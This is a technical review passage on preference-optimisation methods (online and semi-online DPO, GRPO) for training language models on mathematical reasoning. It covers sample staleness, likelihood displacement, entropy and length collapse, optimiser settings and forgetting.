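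Accuracy shows no clear trend as s rises from 1 to 100, but even s = 100 is a short interval in these runs. If a batch has 64 problems, one pass through the roughly 257,000 training problems takes about 4,000 steps, so refreshing every 100 steps means about 40 refreshes per pass. In the iterative method of Pang and colleagues, the model went through the whole training set before writing new solutions. The mathematics runs do not show where performance starts to fall between a refresh every 100 steps and no refresh at all.

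When the training set is small, the same interval s covers more passes over the data. In the instruction-following runs, s = 100 meant about three passes between refreshes, and Lanchantin and colleagues found it too unstable to use. The choice of s should therefore take into account how far the policy moves between refreshes and how often it sees the same pairs.

### How old the samples can be

Offline and online DPO generate the same number of rollouts in a single pass through the problems if both sample N per problem. Offline training needs fewer only if it reuses its pairs in later passes. Training on slightly old samples saves time mainly because the generator and the trainer no longer have to wait for each other at every step.

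Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Asynchronous RLHF*, went further by running generation and training at the same time on separate processors. While the trainer updates on one batch, the generator produces the next with weights that are one step old. They tested this on GSM8K with Rho-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the dataset's solutions. They sampled four rollouts per problem and gave a reward of 1 for an exact match with the answer key.

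| Training of Rho-1B | GSM8K accuracy (%) | Minutes on four GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 40.3 | – |
| PPO, from earlier work | 50.3 | 864 |
| Online DPO, waiting for each batch | 52.2 | 218 |
| Online DPO, asynchronous | 52.6 | 129 |

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the reinforcement learning method from which GRPO was derived, usually trains a second network to predict the reward. The PPO figures come from another team's software on comparable hardware, so they do not establish that DPO is four times as fast.

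The two DPO rows can be compared more directly. Asynchronous training took 41% less time with no loss of accuracy. Noukhovitch and colleagues call this 68% faster, because the asynchronous run did about 1.7 times as much work per minute. Some of the saving may come from faster generation software rather than from overlapping the two jobs, since the synchronous run used slower software in the summarisation version of this set-up. For an 8-billion-parameter chatbot, they gave both runs the same fast software and reserved one processor for generation in each, and the asynchronous run still took 38% less time for the same win rate.

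One step is very little staleness, so to find the limit, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the policy write enough samples for N updates (N means the same as s) and trained on all of them before sampling again. They used a summarisation task, with a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model as the true judge, and varied N from 1 to 64. Each run lasted 256 updates, so N = 64 allowed only four rounds of sampling.

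PPO did best with entirely fresh samples but got much worse as N grew. Online DPO degraded least and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. Larger policies also degraded less. With 2.8 billion parameters, even the run at N = 64 finished close to the best result, whereas several runs of the 410-million-parameter policy finished far below it. A larger reward model did not have this effect.

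Stale rollouts do more harm in the results for GRPO on reasoning tasks. *GAC* (2026) reports that GRPO loses substantial accuracy when its rollouts are 16 steps old and collapses at 32. With a correction to the gradients, Qwen3-8B scored 53.7% using rollouts 16 steps old, against 53.8% with fresh ones. Other methods designed for stale data scored 4 to 5 points lower.

In semi-online DPO with s = 100, the rollouts are about 50 steps old on average, so DPO appears to work with much staler data than GRPO does. But the DPO and GRPO experiments used different models and settings, and a step may have changed the policy much more in one than in the other. Lanchantin and colleagues ran GRPO only with fresh samples, because they knew of no proof that its correction for old data is valid when one reward covers a whole answer. Their results therefore don't compare the two methods at equal staleness.

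Noukhovitch and colleagues think that DPO may be robust to old data because its loss compares two answers. When they trained on only the better of two samples, the method got worse with old data. But GRPO also compares good answers with bad ones, so the comparison cannot be the whole explanation. DPO may also be robust because it makes smaller updates once the policy has separated a pair. In the semi-online mathematics runs, the reference was the same model that wrote the samples. If the policy had since moved a pair's log-ratios apart by 10, β = 0.1 would give a margin of 1, and the weight of the update would fall from 0.5 to 0.27. No experiment has isolated this effect.

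Other work aims to make reinforcement learning work with old samples. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (Yao et al., 2026) recommends restraining the policy's updates and actively shaping the data it learns from. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) uses a different objective, designed for off-policy data. It reports better speed and performance than online DPO and a GRPO variant on tasks including mathematics, with models of up to 7 billion parameters.

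### Online DPO against GRPO

The nearly equal scores of online DPO and GRPO are less surprising when one writes out their updates. Suppose a group of K rollouts has m correct and n incorrect answers. Let g₊ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct answers, and g₋ the same average over the incorrect ones. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) shows that, for rewards of 0 and 1 and without clipping, the GRPO update for the group is

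(√(mn) / K) · (g₊ − g₋)

For online DPO with a randomly drawn pair and a reference identical to the current policy, the average update is

(β/2) · (g₊ − g₋)

The DPO and GRPO updates point in the same direction for any one problem, but they weight problems differently. With eight rollouts, GRPO gives a problem with one correct answer a weight of 0.33 and a problem with four a weight of 0.5, while DPO weights both equally. The GRPO version that Lanchantin and colleagues used leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which makes the difference greater. Its weights are proportional to the number of correct answers times the number of incorrect ones, so the problem with one correct answer gets 7/16 the weight of the problem with four.

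The match is exact only in this simplified case, which has no clipping, division by answer length, fixed DPO reference or stale samples. DPO's update is also noisier because it uses one pair from the group, while GRPO averages over every rollout.

More rollouts helped GRPO only up to a point. Lanchantin and colleagues tried groups of four, eight and 12 rollouts, which scored 55.7%, 58.1% and 57.6% on Math500, and the pattern was the same on NuminaMath. They used groups of eight for the comparison with DPO, so GRPO ran at the best of the three sizes.

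*It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reduced GRPO's group to two answers per problem. If one answer is right and the other wrong, they get advantages of +1 and −1. Otherwise the problem contributes nothing. This is close to online DPO with two rollouts per problem. The paper argues that GRPO works because it contrasts right and wrong answers, not because a large group gives an accurate estimate of the average reward. The gradients from the right and wrong answers share some of their noise, and subtracting one from the other cancels part of it. If they are equally noisy, a plain difference is less noisy than the right answer's gradient alone only when their correlation is above 0.5.

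The experiments compared groups of two and 16 rollouts in five combinations of model and training set, using three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks. Training with groups of two used 0.15 million rollouts instead of 1.2 million, took 21% of the time and kept 98.1% of the final performance. That figure overstates how much of the improvement was kept, because it includes performance the models had before training. Averaged over all five comparisons, accuracy rose from 22.4% to 38.3% with groups of two and to 39.4% with groups of 16. Groups of two therefore delivered about 94% of the improvement in about a fifth of the training time.

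Very small groups may often contain no correct answer to a hard problem. Wu and colleagues argue that visiting a problem eight times with two rollouts each gives at least as good a chance of finding a correct answer as visiting it once with 16, provided the policy does not get worse between visits. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, eight pairs have a 27% chance of including at least one with both a correct and an incorrect answer, almost the same as one group of 16. But this argument assumes equal total sampling, and in the main experiment the small groups had only an eighth as many rollouts. The largest loss was on AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems. One model trained with groups of two solved 46.8% of them in at least one of 32 attempts, compared with 56.4% after training with groups of 16, a difference of about three problems.

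Wu and colleagues did not train a DPO model. Their experiment supports the idea that a right and a wrong answer provide most of the learning signal, but it does not show whether a model trained with the DPO loss would score the same as one trained with two-rollout GRPO under matched settings.

### Results on Qwen models

Two projects in early 2025 applied iterative DPO to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extensive mathematical pretraining. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) followed up on the success of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. They trained on problems from MATH and NuminaMath and released the results as Online-DPO-R1, though they describe the method as iterative DPO.

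The *Online-DPO-R1* model card describes iterative DPO as comparable to a PPO run from the same base model on five benchmarks. It says the same of a simpler method that samples many answers and imitates the correct ones. Training on wrong answers was therefore not clearly necessary here, whereas in the first round of Pang and colleagues, DPO performed much better than imitation.

In the second project, developers trained a model called DPO-VP with six rounds of DPO, using verifier labels on 8,000 problems. Its average benchmark score rose from 32.0 to 48.2, close to the scores of models trained by reinforcement learning, with much less computation. Working in rounds let the developers sample and train separately, and the small problem set limited the computation needed. However, comparisons between separately released models are imprecise, because the models can differ in training problems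 and tuning effort as well as in algorithm.

In another DPO-VP test, a single round of DPO improved Qwen2.5-7B but had little effect on Llama-3.1-8B. Lanchantin and colleagues gained 6.3 points on Math500 using offline DPO with the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model, so Llama models can learn from self-written pairs. Their training set was about 30 times as large, which may partly explain the difference.

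Later research gives reason for caution about gains on Qwen. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using GRPO with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so most of the usual gain did not require that information.

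Llama and OLMo models did not show the effect. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to a bias in GRPO that strengthens behaviors the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often writes its solutions in the style of Python code, without running any code. In this model, that style correlates with correct answers, so making it more frequent raises accuracy. Because this explanation depends on GRPO's bias, it does not imply that DPO with random labels would produce the same gain.

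Some of the effect may also come from a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that papers should compare trained models with the original model's best score under ordinary prompting. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues reported that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 19.4% on MATH-500 over the default prompt, with no training. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a company research note, makes a rough correction by raising the starting score 15 points, which reduces the gain from correct rewards to about 15 points and the gain from random rewards to about 5.

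Memorised test problems could also make the results harder to interpret, since Qwen2.5's pretraining data seems to include material from common benchmarks. On newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in that data, the model improved steadily with accurate rewards but not with random or incorrect ones.

DPO-VP's gain of 16.2 points is about the size of Graphcore's correction. The gain may still be genuine, but the starting average of 32.0 is too uncertain to show how much mathematics the model learned. The comparison with reinforcement learning is less affected, because both methods would have benefited from the same low start. The results on Llama models are stronger evidence for the value of fresh samples, because those models do not improve with random rewards.

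### New ability or more reliable answers

Training can raise accuracy by letting a model solve problems it could never solve before, or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to separate these effects by comparing pass@1, the share of problems solved in one attempt, with pass@k, the share solved in at least one of k attempts.

A model that solves a problem 20% of the time has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. If training raises the success rate to 80%, pass@1 quadruples, but pass@8 rises only from 83% to almost 100%. For a much harder problem, an increase from 0.1% to 5% would hardly affect pass@1 but would raise pass@8 from under 1% to 34%. A large gain in pass@1 with a flat pass@8 therefore suggests that training mostly helped on problems the model could already solve some of the time.

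In the single-round DPO-VP test, pass@8 hardly changed, a likely result given how pairs are built. With eight rollouts, a problem can supply a pair only if at least one rollout is correct, which is also the condition for counting as solved under pass@8. Problems with no correct rollout give no direct training signal, so the model can improve on them only by generalising from other problems or by solving one by luck later in training. Pang and colleagues avoided this limit by adding human solutions.

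More rounds could extend the set of solvable problems step by step, and a one-round test would not show this. Wu and colleagues report results for longer training, but with GRPO rather than DPO. The averages below cover their five benchmarks, before and after training on MATH with groups of 16.

| Model | Mean accuracy before (%) | After (%) | Pass@32 before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
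| Qwen-1.5B | 18.1 | 34.3 | 49.9 | 55.6 |
| Qwen-7B | 21.3 | 39.9 | 52.4 | 56.2 |
| DS-1.5B | 33.3 | 43.8 | 53.5 | 63.6 |

For the two Qwen models, mean accuracy rose by 16 to 19 points and pass@32 by only 4 to 6, so most of their improvement was in reliability. On AMC 2023, the larger Qwen model's pass@32 fell from 85.3% to 80.8%, while its mean accuracy rose from 38.4% to 61.8%. It apparently could no longer solve some problems that it had solved occasionally before training.

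DS-1.5B does not fit this pattern, because its pass@32 rose by almost as much as its mean accuracy. It also took 4.5 times as long to train as the Qwen model of the same size, which suggests that it writes much longer answers. If many of its answers were hitting a length limit before it was trained, learning to finish in time would raise both measures without any new mathematical ability. The averages alone are not enough to distinguish this from real progress on hard problems.

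Pang and colleagues tested majority voting, in which the model writes many answers and submits the most common one. With 32 solutions sampled per problem, four rounds of DPO raised the accuracy of the vote from 70.7% to 88.7%. If training had only made the model repeat its most common answer more often, this accuracy would have stayed about the same, so the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on many problems. The original model may still have occasionally answered those problems correctly, so the result does not prove that training enabled the model to solve them for the first time.

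## Measurements inside training runs: probability, entropy and length

A DPO run can go wrong even when the verifier labels every pair correctly. The loss may improve while the chosen traces become less likely, the policy may stop varying its answers, or the answers may get shorter until they contain no reasoning. These problems show up late in benchmark scores, so researchers also log the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, the entropy of the next-token predictions (how uncertain they are) and the length of the rollouts.

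### What the DPO gradient controls

Let m be the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

∇loss = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)]

The weight σ(−m) shrinks as the policy separates the chosen answer from the rejected one. The loss depends only on the gap between the two, so it doesn't stop the chosen answer's probability from falling.

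Suppose β = 0.1, and during training the log-probability of a chosen trace falls by 20 while that of the rejected trace falls by 60. The reward gap is then 0.1 × (−20 + 60) = 4, and the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.02. The loss would have dropped by the same amount if the chosen trace had gained 20 and the rejected one had lost 20. In the first case, the chosen trace has become about 500 million times less likely. Over 2,000 tokens, though, each token's probability falls by only about 1% on average, so the damage depends on which answers gained the probability that the trace lost.

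The update pushes the chosen answer up, so it may seem odd that its probability can fall. It can because both answers depend on the same weights. Write g_c and g_r for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. After one small step of gradient descent, the changes are approximately proportional to

- ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r for the chosen answer
- g_c · g_r − ‖g_r‖² for the rejected answer
- ‖g_c − g_r‖² for the difference between them

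The last quantity is never negative, so the gap grows. But the chosen answer loses probability whenever g_c · g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖², which happens if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. For example, if g_c has length 1, g_r has length 2 and their dot product is 1.6, the chosen answer changes by −0.6 and the rejected one by −2.4, so the gap grows by 1.8.

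### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss improves. This does little harm if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, such as paraphrases. They call it catastrophic if the probability goes to much worse answers.

Their simplest experiments show that displacement requires neither long answers nor a large dataset. Each run used one-word answers and a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" gained much of the lost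 probability. These drops are averaged over ten prompts and measured to the lowest point in training.

A language model's output layer holds a vector for each token. DPO on a one-word pair raises the probability of tokens whose vectors align with the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. If "No" is chosen and "Never" is rejected, their vectors presumably have much in common, and the subtraction removes what they share. The remaining direction can favour words that are unrelated to "No" or mean the opposite.

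For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings, the vectors that the network computes at each position before it predicts the next token. Let H_c and H_r be the sums of these vectors over the chosen and rejected answers. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

CHES = H_c · H_r − ‖H_c‖²

This is the condition from the previous section with embeddings in place of gradients, so a higher score predicts more displacement. To test it, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in two chat datasets by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking and trained a model on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, groups with higher scores always showed more displacement, for every model, and the chosen answers in the lowest-scoring group became more likely. Edit distance, which some recipes use to choose pairs, did not predict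 displacement.

Training models to refuse unsafe requests made them refuse less often. For each request, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote two answers. A judge model ranked refusals above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training requests from 74.4% to 33.4%, with a similar drop on held-out requests. Gemma-2B-IT's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For over 70% of requests both answers were refusals, so training mostly lowered the probability of one refusal in favour of another, and compliance became more likely.

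Each model wrote both answers in its own pairs, so self-written data do not prevent displacement. But the models wrote the answers once, before training, which makes this offline DPO. In an online run, a model that had begun to comply would soon produce pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, and training on these would push it back toward refusing. Razin and colleagues did not test this, but they found that mixed pairs tended to have lower scores than pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers.

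Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a term that directly raises the chosen answers' probability also stopped the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

### Traces that share most of their steps

A verifier ensures that each pair has one right and one wrong answer, so a pair can't be the equivalent of two refusals. The two texts can still be very similar. Suppose two solutions are identical for 300 tokens, then one has 48 ÷ 2 = 24 and the other has 48 ÷ 2 = 26. The shared tokens cancel in the DPO gradient, so the whole update comes from the text after the split. The wrong solution continues with 48 + 26 = 74, which is correct arithmetic and nearly identical to 48 + 24 = 72 in the right solution. Lowering the probability of the first line is likely to lower the probability of the second too.

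The shared steps can also lose probability as a side effect. Let S be the sum of the hidden embeddings over the shared steps, and A and B the sums over the right and wrong endings. The CHES score becomes

(S + A) · (B − A)

In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the dot products between the embeddings of different answers were positive. If the wrong ending is longer, B − A will therefore tend to point in the same direction as S, and a long shared beginning makes the score larger. As a crude simplification, suppose all the dot products are equal. The score is then proportional to n_c(n_r − n_c), where n_c and n_r are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. If the rejected answer is 50 tokens longer than the chosen one, the score is ten times as large for a 400-token chosen answer as for a 40-token one.

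Wrong answers are often longer than correct ones. Lanchantin and colleagues found that at the start of online training, their model's short answers to math problems were more likely to be correct than its long ones. Razin and colleagues used chat and refusal data, so the prediction for reasoning traces remains untested.

### The squeezing effect

Probabilities can also fall for reasons other than similarity within a pair. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) studied how lowering the probability of one output affects all the others. The model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A gradient step that lowers one token's log-probability reduces that token's logit and raises every other logit in proportion to its token's current probability, so the most likely of those other tokens gains the most.

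Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and training takes one step of size 1 on the logits.

| Update | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| Push D down | 95.7% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Push A down | 88.6% | 6.9% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Push A up | 91.2% | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Pushing down D frees less than one percentage point of probability, but A gains nearly six. Most of that gain comes from B and C, which the update did not target. Ren calls this the squeezing effect, and shows that it gets stronger when the rejected token is less likely and when the distribution is already concentrated. Pushing down A, the most likely token, spreads the probability out slightly instead.

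DPO also pushes up the probability of the chosen token. If the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, the side effects on other tokens cancel, so there is no squeezing. Two real answers meet this condition only up to the point where they diverge. In a small simulation with 16 tokens, Ren trained on random chosen and rejected sequences of equal length. Training on the chosen sequences alone flattened the predictions, but training on both concentrated them.

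Ren then ran offline DPO on small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with chat data. The probability of nearly every tracked answer fell, including the chosen ones. It rose for a text made by taking the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen answer. Ren's explanation is that each chosen answer gets one strong push up from its own pair, but also many weak pushes down from the rejected answers to other prompts, which accumulate. The effect grows as training makes the rejected answers less likely. Ren links this effect to the repetitive text that overtrained models sometimes write.

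On-policy sampling should weaken the effect, because the policy usually gives its own rejected answers a fairly high probability. Online DPO also replaces a rejected answer before many updates can make it improbable. Ren did not train with on-policy pairs, but did fine-tune a model on both the chosen and the rejected answers before offline DPO, which made the rejected ones more likely at the start. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model's answers beat those from the usual recipe 47% of the time before DPO and 69% after four epochs. With Claude 3 as the judge, they won 47% and 60% of the time.

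Sampling from the policy cannot remove the effect entirely, because long traces contain some unlikely tokens. If such tokens hold 1% of the probability at each position, a 2,000-token trace will include about 20 of them, and some may be the errors that made the answer wrong.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, dispute how far squeezing explains a whole training run. They argue that a result about one downward push need not hold over thousands of updates that also push chosen answers up. They split the DPO gradient into its upward and downward parts and, at each checkpoint, measured whether each part moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. In offline DPO on prompts like those in training, the upward part accounted for most of this movement and the downward part had no clear effect. On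 a different set of prompts, the downward part began to move the model towards its final answers only late in training.

In PPO and GRPO, which sample from the current policy, the downward part worked against the upward part and did not move the model towards any stable target. Wang and colleagues think this helps keep the policy exploring. They did not test online DPO, but its update for a single problem points in nearly the same direction as GRPO's, so their GRPO result is the closest available evidence. That result agrees with the third row of the table, where pushing down a likely token spreads probability out, and suggests that Ren's account describes offline training better than online training.

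### Does a likelihood term help?

A common remedy for falling probabilities is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) term mentioned earlier. Pang and colleagues divide it by the answer's length:

total loss = DPO loss − α · log π(y_c|x) / length of y_c

They found it decisive, but Lanchantin and colleagues found it useless. The results from Leng and colleagues, whose experiments with groups of answers appeared earlier, fall in between.

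| Experiment | Pairs | Before training (%) | DPO (%) | DPO with NLL term (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, GSM8K | Fixed for one round | 55.6 | 61.8 | 73.1 |
| Pang and colleagues, MATH | Fixed for one round | 12.5 | 12.4 | 17.7 |
| Pang and colleagues, ARC-Challenge | Fixed for one round | 77.8 | 82.8 | 84.8 |
| Leng and colleagues, six mathematics benchmarks | Online | – | 43.5 | 45.7 |
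| Lanchantin and colleagues, validation problems | Online and semi-online | – | No visible difference | No visible difference |

Lanchantin and colleagues explain their result by noting that the chosen answers' probabilities did not fall much in their runs, so the term had nothing to correct. This explanation fits the GSM8K runs of Pang and colleagues, where those probabilities fell without the term and rose with it. It doesn't fit their runs on MATH and ARC-Challenge, where plain DPO left the probabilities roughly level, yet the term still added 5.3 and 2.0 points. The term must therefore do more than prevent the probabilities from falling.

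The source of the pairs doesn't fully explain the results either. Pang and colleagues' models generated nearly all of their own pairs, as in the online runs. On GSM8K, Pang and colleagues also added human solutions, which may account for part of the large gain there because the model may have assigned them low probability. But the term also helped on ARC-Challenge, which has no human-written reasoning.

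A better candidate explanation is how long the pairs stay in use. Pang and colleagues trained for up to 5,000 steps in each GSM8K round, with 16 pairs per step, or about 1.4 passes over a fixed set. That gave the policy time to move away from the answers it was training on, and the rejected ones time to become improbable. The runs of Lanchantin and colleagues received fresh rollouts at least every 100 steps. However, Leng and colleagues gained 2.2 points from the term with online pairs, so fresh samples do not always make it redundant.

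The starting model may matter as well. Lanchantin and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which was already good at following instructions. Leng and colleagues started from a base model, which may still have had to learn how to lay out a solution and mark its final answer. Imitating correct answers teaches this directly. For Llama 2 on GSM8K, imitating its own correct solutions worked better than plain DPO, so that model also had something to gain from imitation. No experiment has separated the effect of the starting model from that of the age of the pairs. The most useful missing test is the offline run of Lanchantin and colleagues with the term added, since they tried the term only with refreshed samples.

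When Pang and colleagues trained a model only to imitate chosen solutions, the probability of the rejected solutions rose almost as much as that of the chosen ones, because right and wrong solutions share most of their text. DPO with a negative log-likelihood term for the chosen solutions raised their probability and lowered that of the rejected ones.

A higher probability for the chosen answers also doesn't reliably indicate a better model. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Cohere models with 7 and 35 billion parameters on fixed chat pairs, using three losses and six settings of each. The best models did not always combine high probabilities for chosen answers with low ones for rejected answers. Models with higher probabilities for chosen answers tended to recall facts better, while those with slightly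 lower ones tended to produce more varied output and do better on new prompts.

Shi and colleagues suggest two warning signs that the fall in probability has gone too far. One is a drop in the entropy of the ten most likely tokens. This entropy rises as a chosen token's probability drops toward that of the other tokens, then falls once other tokens have become more likely. The other sign is a drop in the total probability of those ten tokens, which makes the output more random. In online training on mathematics, the first sign is ambiguous because entropy usually falls anyway.

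### Entropy collapse

Lanchantin and colleagues measured the entropy of each next-token prediction and averaged it over all the tokens in the rollouts. On mathematics, this average fell sharply in every run that refreshed its samples, whether the method was semi-online DPO, online DPO or GRPO. The average rollout length stayed stable, so tracking length alone would not have revealed the drop in entropy.

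The rollouts for offline DPO came from the starting model, not the model in training, so the measurement could not have detected a collapse, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out. Although offline DPO appeared to be the exception, the comparison therefore does not show that offline training preserves entropy.

Losing entropy matters because DPO needs rollouts that differ. Suppose a solution has 20 points where the model chooses between two equally likely continuations, which gives about a million possible paths. If training makes one continuation 99% likely at each point, a single path has an 82% probability, and all eight rollouts follow it 20% of the time. Identical rollouts are all right or all wrong, so they cannot form a pair.

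Learning naturally removes some entropy, because the ideal policy under a verifier drops wrong traces and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions. If the starting model solves a problem 34% of the time, the total log-probability of each correct trace has to rise by only log(1/0.34), or about 1.1. A model that becomes nearly certain about every token has lost far more entropy than this requires, unless most of the original variety was in the wrong traces.

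Squeezing could contribute to the collapse, but online training can cause it without squeezing. The policy's own correct traces consist mostly of tokens that already have high probability, and raising that probability concentrates the distribution, as in the last row of the earlier table. When the model usually succeeds, the chosen trace is also typical of its output, so training makes typical outputs even more likely.

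To counter the collapse, Lanchantin and colleagues added an entropy reward to the loss. They tried four strengths between 0.0001 and 0.0005 and more than one refresh interval, but found no reliable way to keep entropy stable and left the problem for later work. Neither the NLL term nor combining the group version of DPO with a GRPO loss helped. Entropy fell less in the instruction-following runs, which they suggest may be because the reward model gives graded scores and improvement is more gradual.

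### Length collapse

When Lanchantin and colleagues used online DPO on mathematics with a fixed reference model, answers could become extremely short, and accuracy on validation problems fell when they did. Faster training made this more likely. When they updated the reference model to follow the policy, answers gradually became longer.

They trace the collapse to the starting model's answers, which were either very short or very long. The short ones were more often correct at first, so the chosen answers tended to be short. The policy learned to write short answers and eventually left out reasoning it needed.

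This explains why length could fall, but not why it falls more with a fixed reference, which is supposed to limit how far the policy moves. The weight σ(−m) may explain the difference, though Lanchantin and colleagues did not test this. Once the policy has moved away from a fixed reference, it gives its own new answers a higher probability, on average, than the reference does. This difference adds up over tokens, so long answers tend to have higher implicit rewards than short ones.

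Suppose the difference in log-probability averages 0.05 per token. A 200-token answer then has a log-ratio of 10, and a 1,000-token answer has one of 50. If the short answer is chosen and β = 0.1, the gap m is −4 and the pair gets a weight of 0.98. If the long answer is chosen, m is +4 and the weight is 0.02. Pairs in which the short answer is chosen would therefore get about 55 times as much weight as pairs in which the long one is. If the reference matched the policy, both kinds would get a weight of 0.5.

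The same arithmetic would explain why the instruction-following runs could use a fixed reference. Their β was 0.01, so the weights in this example would be 0.60 and 0.40. Their reward model also favoured long answers, which pushed length up rather than down.

Dividing a loss by answer length can bring back a preference for short answers. Each token in a 100-token answer then counts ten times as much as a token in a 1,000-token answer. Lanchantin and colleagues found GRPO less stable with this division, and saw a similar tendency with a length-normalised NLL term.

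### Sudden divergence

Lanchantin and colleagues report that DPO runs often diverged without warning. They reduced the problem by changing a setting in Adam, the standard algorithm for turning gradients into weight updates. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and divides it by a measure of the gradient's recent size:

step = learning rate × average gradient / (typical size of gradient + ε)

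The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the gradient is steady and ε is tiny, the fraction is close to 1 no matter how small the gradient is, so when the loss is nearly flat, random noise can move the weights as far as a real signal would.

With a typical gradient of 10⁻⁶, the fraction is 0.99 at ε = 10⁻⁸ and 0.01 at ε = 10⁻⁴. With a gradient of 10⁻³, it is about 1 at ε = 10⁻⁸ and 0.91 at ε = 10⁻⁴. A larger ε therefore suppresses the weakest updates and leaves the strong ones almost unchanged. Lanchantin and colleagues used 10⁻⁴ for mathematics, 10⁻⁵ for a run that mixed mathematics with chat, and 10⁻⁸ for chat alone. They found that a higher learning rate or a looser limit on gradient size can make up for the slower learning that a larger ε causes. They did not report how often runs diverged at each value, so the advice rests on their experience with tuning.

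### Newer remedies

Recent proposals change the loss, the optimiser or the balance between pushing probabilities up and pushing them down. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty behind DPO. It shows that the DPO loss is the same whether the penalty covers all possible answers or only those in the data. In the second case, the best policy can give every answer in the data 37% of its reference probability or less. The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, uses a penalty without this flaw. In effect, it divides β by the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference's, so β doubles if a chosen answer's probability halves.

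They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on fixed pairs of summaries and measured how often GPT-4 preferred its output to the starting model's.

| Passes over the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the damage from overtraining, but the trained model was hardly better than the starting model. Under DPO, 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it in each later pass, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO.

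The method may not suit long reasoning traces, and Pipano and colleagues did not run it on any. It assigns an answer with probability ratio t an implicit reward of β(log t)/t, which peaks at t = e, or about 2.7. Past that point, raising a chosen trace's probability would lower its reward. If the log-probability fell by 20, a small change for a 2,000-token trace, the 1/t factor would multiply β by about 500 million.

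Luo, Deng and colleagues change the optimiser instead in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). They attribute squeezing to downward pushes that grow fastest in directions where the loss curves sharply. Their method shifts the output layer's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This adds almost no computation because only the output layer shifts. With Pythia-2.8B on summarisation, the chosen answers became more likely and the model's most probable outputs did not gain probability. They also report better benchmark results on three models.

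Wang and colleagues found that the roles of the upward and downward parts change during training, so they vary the strength of both over time. They report improvements over the standard methods in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use. For GRPO, Ren describes a way to find tokens in wrong answers that training should not penalise, because penalising them would hold back the correct answers. The method raised average mathematics scores across several Qwen2.5 models. It comes closest to addressing the problem of nearly identical traces, but it was not designed for DPO.

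### Forgetting

As a model moves away from its starting point, it can also lose skills that the training data do not cover. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities better. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot.

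They also tested whether fresh samples or training on wrong answers reduced forgetting. Two on-policy methods caused less forgetting than two offline ones, whether or not they used wrong answers. This suggests that sampling from the policy reduces forgetting. The offline methods included SimPO, a relative of DPO, but none of the four methods was online DPO.

One reason to expect this result is that a policy can become perfectly accurate with a small change, by keeping only the correct answers it already gives. If it starts with a 34% success rate, this requires a KL divergence of only about 1.1. Imitating someone else's solutions can require a much larger divergence, because the model may assign those texts very low probability.

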